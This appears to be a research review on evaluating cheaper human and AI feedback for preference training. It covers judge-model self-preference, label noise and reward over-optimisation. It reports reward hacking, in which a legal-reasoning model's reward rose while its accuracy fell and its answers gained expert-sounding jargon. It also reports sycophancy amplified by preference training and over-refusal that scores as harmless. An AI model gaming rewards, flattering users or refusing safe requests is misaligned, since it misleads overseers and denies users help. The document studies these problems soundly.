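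Testing on more prompts does not remove the variation between training runs. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), ten DPO runs on HH-RLHF had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Two runs of the same method would therefore differ by more than 3.9 points about one time in twenty. Averaging five runs of each method reduces the 3.9 points to 1.7.

### Who supplied the labels and who judged the results

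The table sets the main studies against this procedure.

| Study | Claimed saving or gain | Baseline | Source of the labels | Judge of the result | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Labels over 10 times cheaper | Full human labelling | PaLM 2 | People | Harmlessness |
| Muldrew and colleagues | A third fewer labels on film reviews | Random choice | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | None |
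| Xu and colleagues (RLTHF) | 93–94% fewer human labels | Full labelling and random choice | GPT-4o, and human labels altered by a reward model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None |
| Yeh and Li | Better models from less data | Uncleaned data | Existing datasets | GPT-4o and a reward model | Only overall scores on a safety dataset |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Most of the gain for a few hundred dollars | Human data at equal cost | Qwen-3-32B | gpt-oss-20b | None |
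| Oh and colleagues | No consistent gain | Random choice | Reward models and GPT-5 models | The same models | Harmlessness win rate |
| Asghari and colleagues | 90% fewer labels | Offline RLHF | Gemini-based reward model | The same reward model | None |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues (Crowd-SFT) | Closer to a target emotion; no saving measured | Training on pooled data | Stored Reddit comments | Distance from the target | None |

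Only Lee and colleagues based their main results on people's judgements of the trained models. Both Banerjee and colleagues and Yeh and Li used a model as the judge and had people check small samples of its judgements. In three of the studies, the same model or models supplied the training labels and scored the results, so a method could score well by fitting the labelling model's preferences.

The Skywork team used live annotators for its data, but its main result was a reward model's benchmark score, which is only indirect evidence of how a language model behaves.

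Simulated annotators are a reasonable way to try out many ideas cheaply. But most of the large savings were measured with simulated annotators, so a team that wants to rely on such a saving would have to run its own trial with human annotators.

### When people judged the outcome

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labels in RLHF with labels from a language model. In a comparison that first appeared in 2023, Lee and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 models both ways and had people rank the responses.

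| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to the SFT model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to the SFT model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

Neither direct comparison differed significantly from 50%. Both methods produced longer responses than the SFT model, which could have swayed the evaluators, but both still beat it after a correction for length. Even when the labelling model was no larger than the model being trained, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time.

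In a separate test, people rated 88% of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, compared with 76% of the RLHF model's and 64% of the SFT model's. A harmless answer may still be incorrect or unhelpful. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), researchers developed a hybrid of human and AI feedback because plain RLAIF sometimes made answers less harmful but also less correct.

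This is still the best evidence that model-made labels can preserve quality, but it comes from old models and from tasks on which a language model's opinion is probably close to a crowdworker's. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports a more discouraging result for small models, whose accuracy falls to chance when they label their own data on subjective questions.

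Newer comparisons mostly rely on models as judges. Banerjee and colleagues' 2026 study had a second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, compare responses from five models per task. It agreed with the main judge on 84% of helpfulness comparisons but only 66% of summary comparisons, where synthetic data had its clearest win.

### How model judges favour familiar writing

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model acting as a judge favours other models fine-tuned on its answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another.

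The leakage score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average win rate that student gets from the two judges. The excess is expressed as a percentage of that average. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 62% and Gemini gives the same student 38%. The average is 50%, so the excess is 12 points, or 24% of the average. The actual score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. The score between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero.

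The leakage was smaller when the large models supplied only preference labels for DPO, with a score of 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 52.6% and 47.4%. That bias of 2.6 points is still larger than RLTHF's lead over full human labelling, which was about 2 points. Testing more prompts would reduce sampling error but not this bias.

Switching to another judge from the same company may not be enough. For students fine-tuned on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was still 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, but only 2.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The judges could barely identify their own students' writing, yet a small classifier identified the students with 82.4% accuracy. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had a similar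 effect.

Current models also favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. To separate bias from quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured themselves, even though the models' names were hidden. On average, they ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher, which is equivalent to winning 17 percentage points more of the comparisons with the other seven answers.

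Models' preference for their own outputs probably comes mostly from style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge selections from a shared list of story constraints, so the judges saw no model's prose. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) complicates this explanation a little. Even among the outputs they found most predictable, judges favoured their own on coding tasks, though hardly at all on health questions.

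A team should therefore choose a judge model unrelated to the models that wrote or labelled the team's training data, and use human judgements to correct any remaining bias. Suppose the judge gives the new model a win rate of 58% on 2,048 prompts, and people judge 400 of the same comparisons. If the new model wins 54% of those 400 according to people and 59% according to the judge, the team subtracts the 5-point difference from 58% and reports 53%.

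The correction has its own margin of error, which depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. At 25% disagreement, roughly the rate for Banerjee and colleagues' judge, that margin is 4.9 points. This is the same as for the 400 human verdicts alone, so this simple correction gains nothing from the other 1,648 prompts. If the judge disagreed with people on only 10% of prompts, the overall margin would be about 3.7 points, and using the judge would be worthwhile.

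### How wrong labels affect the trained model

Cheaper labels often contain more mistakes. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how quickly mistakes damage a model. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied "correct" labels, and they deliberately corrupted between 5% and 50% of them before training a 770-million-parameter model with DPO. The same reward model judged the results.

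When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each 10-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model beat the SFT model more than half the time.

The damage speeds up because wrong labels cancel right ones. If a share e of labels is wrong at random, the number needed to establish which of two kinds of response people prefer is proportional to

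e(1 − e) / (1 − 2e)²

Raising the share of wrong labels from 20% to 30% triples the number of labels needed. Raising it from 30% to 40% multiplies the number by 4.6, and at 50% no number of labels is enough.

Mislabelling appears to do less harm in experiments on existing datasets. In *On Symmetric Losses*, reversing 40% of HH-RLHF's labels lowered DPO's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6%, and reversing 40% of UltraFeedback's lowered it from 60.3% to 55.5%. These results are not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, who began with labels that were perfect by their judge's standard. HH-RLHF already contains many mistakes, which had weakened the model before any labels were reversed.

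Both experiments used errors without a consistent direction. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds (random reversals, more errors on close pairs, and noise in the reward scores) and found that they did similar harm. A language model's mistakes are often consistent, so even a small share of wrong labels can all reinforce the same bad habit. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as biased with little noise. A low error rate is therefore less reassuring for model-made labels than for human ones.

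### Rising scores and falling quality

A reward model only estimates what people want, and training pushes the language model towards the errors in that estimate. In reward over-optimisation, the reward keeps rising while real quality peaks and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2023, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that their experiment used a second, fixed reward model in place of human judgement.

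*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a severe case in a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the model's reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a separate count over 320 questions, the model at the end of training got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. A judge who looked only for signs of expertise would probably have preferred the new answers.

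An imperfect reward does not always lead to this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks responses correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring response does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour responses that training will lead the model to produce.

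*Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that a reward model that correctly ranks only the best 10% of responses can guide training almost as well as a perfect one, even if it misjudges most of the rest. Average accuracy on a test set, which RLTHF and self-training report for their reward models, can therefore be misleading. A more relevant test is how accurately the reward model ranks the trained model's best responses.

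Collecting fewer human labels could make over-optimisation worse, since the reward model is constrained by less human judgement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but by less each time. A team can also have people compare responses from models saved at several points in training. If the reward rises between two of these points but the human win rate falls, the earlier model is better.

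Tests of general ability are a useful second check, since they exposed the collapses that high win rates concealed in Oh and colleagues' experiments.

### Refusals, honesty and sycophancy

None of the eight studies in the table measured how often the trained models refused safe requests, answered honestly or agreed with users who were wrong. Lee and colleagues' harmlessness ratings come closest, but a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on them. These studies therefore don't show whether cheaper feedback preserves safety in this wider sense.

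To test refusals, a team needs both dangerous requests and safe requests that resemble them, such as asking how to kill a process on a computer. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) warns that refusal rates do not show whether the answers a model does give are safe or helpful, so people have to read those answers. It also cites a 2026 finding that models used to judge harmfulness can perform close to chance on the unusual prompts that testers use to provoke bad behaviour.

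Measuring rare failures requires large samples. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 dangerous requests, then at the 95% confidence level its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.

Honesty tests can mix questions with known answers and questions nobody can answer. The team should count confident false answers separately from admissions of ignorance, because admitting ignorance lowers a model's accuracy score but is more honest than guessing.

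Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how preference training can increase it. If labellers tend to choose answers that accept the user's assumptions, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then makes the model more sycophantic. A cheaper method that copies a small set of such labels across a large dataset could spread this bias further.

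The human data may contribute less to the problem than this implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred responses in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment were somewhat more validating on average, but that ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines the demonstrations as well as the preference data, which is a good reason to test a model both after SFT and after preference training.

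A basic test is to ask each model every question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion added. The opinion should be wrong in some cases and right in others, since a model that always disagrees with the user is no improvement. Suppose that, on 500 questions with wrong opinions added, the model trained on fully labelled data abandons a correct answer 10% of the time and the model trained on cheaper feedback does so 13% of the time. The 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the test would be too small to show whether the cheaper model is worse.

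As with label audits, an important subject needs its own sample. If it makes up only 5% of 2,048 prompts, its win rate has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. A team could also test whether a model labeller matches some groups of people better than others. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) uses logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change a probability, to examine what affects whether a model's label agrees with a human one. The team could use the same method and include raters' backgrounds among the factors.

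### Full human labelling as a flawed standard

A method that uses 6% of the human labels may not lose quality, even under better tests, because full human labelling is noisy too. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences on one benchmark were wrong. By the formula above, about 1,070 labels with 10% errors show the direction of a preference as clearly as 10,000 labels with 30% errors. This assumes that the errors are random and that the smaller set covers the same subjects. The second condition is often harder to meet.

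Experiments on trained models support the argument. Yeh and Li removed pairs whose labels conflicted with the scores from most of their six reward models, then trained models with eight algorithms on four datasets. The smaller, cleaned set gave a higher average reward than the full set in 30 of the 32 combinations. In one of the other two, the average reward fell sharply, from 6.9 to 4.3, on HelpSteer2, a dataset that people had already checked carefully.

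Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, also got better results from a selected part of the data than from all of it. They estimated how much training on each preference pair would improve the model's performance on a separate validation set. Pairs with the lowest estimates taught the model little and those with the highest led to overfitting, so the researchers kept the pairs in between. They also found that a pair that helps one model can harm another, so the selection may need to be redone for each new model.

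These results make it plausible that RLTHF could match or beat full labelling, as Xu and colleagues report. They do not show that fewer human labels are enough, because both cleaning methods started with fully labelled datasets. A fair trial should therefore include a third comparison model, trained on the full human labels after the same kind of cleaning. If the cheaper method beats the model trained on raw labels but loses to the one trained on cleaned labels, its advantage probably came from the cleaning, and the missing human labels would probably have improved it further.
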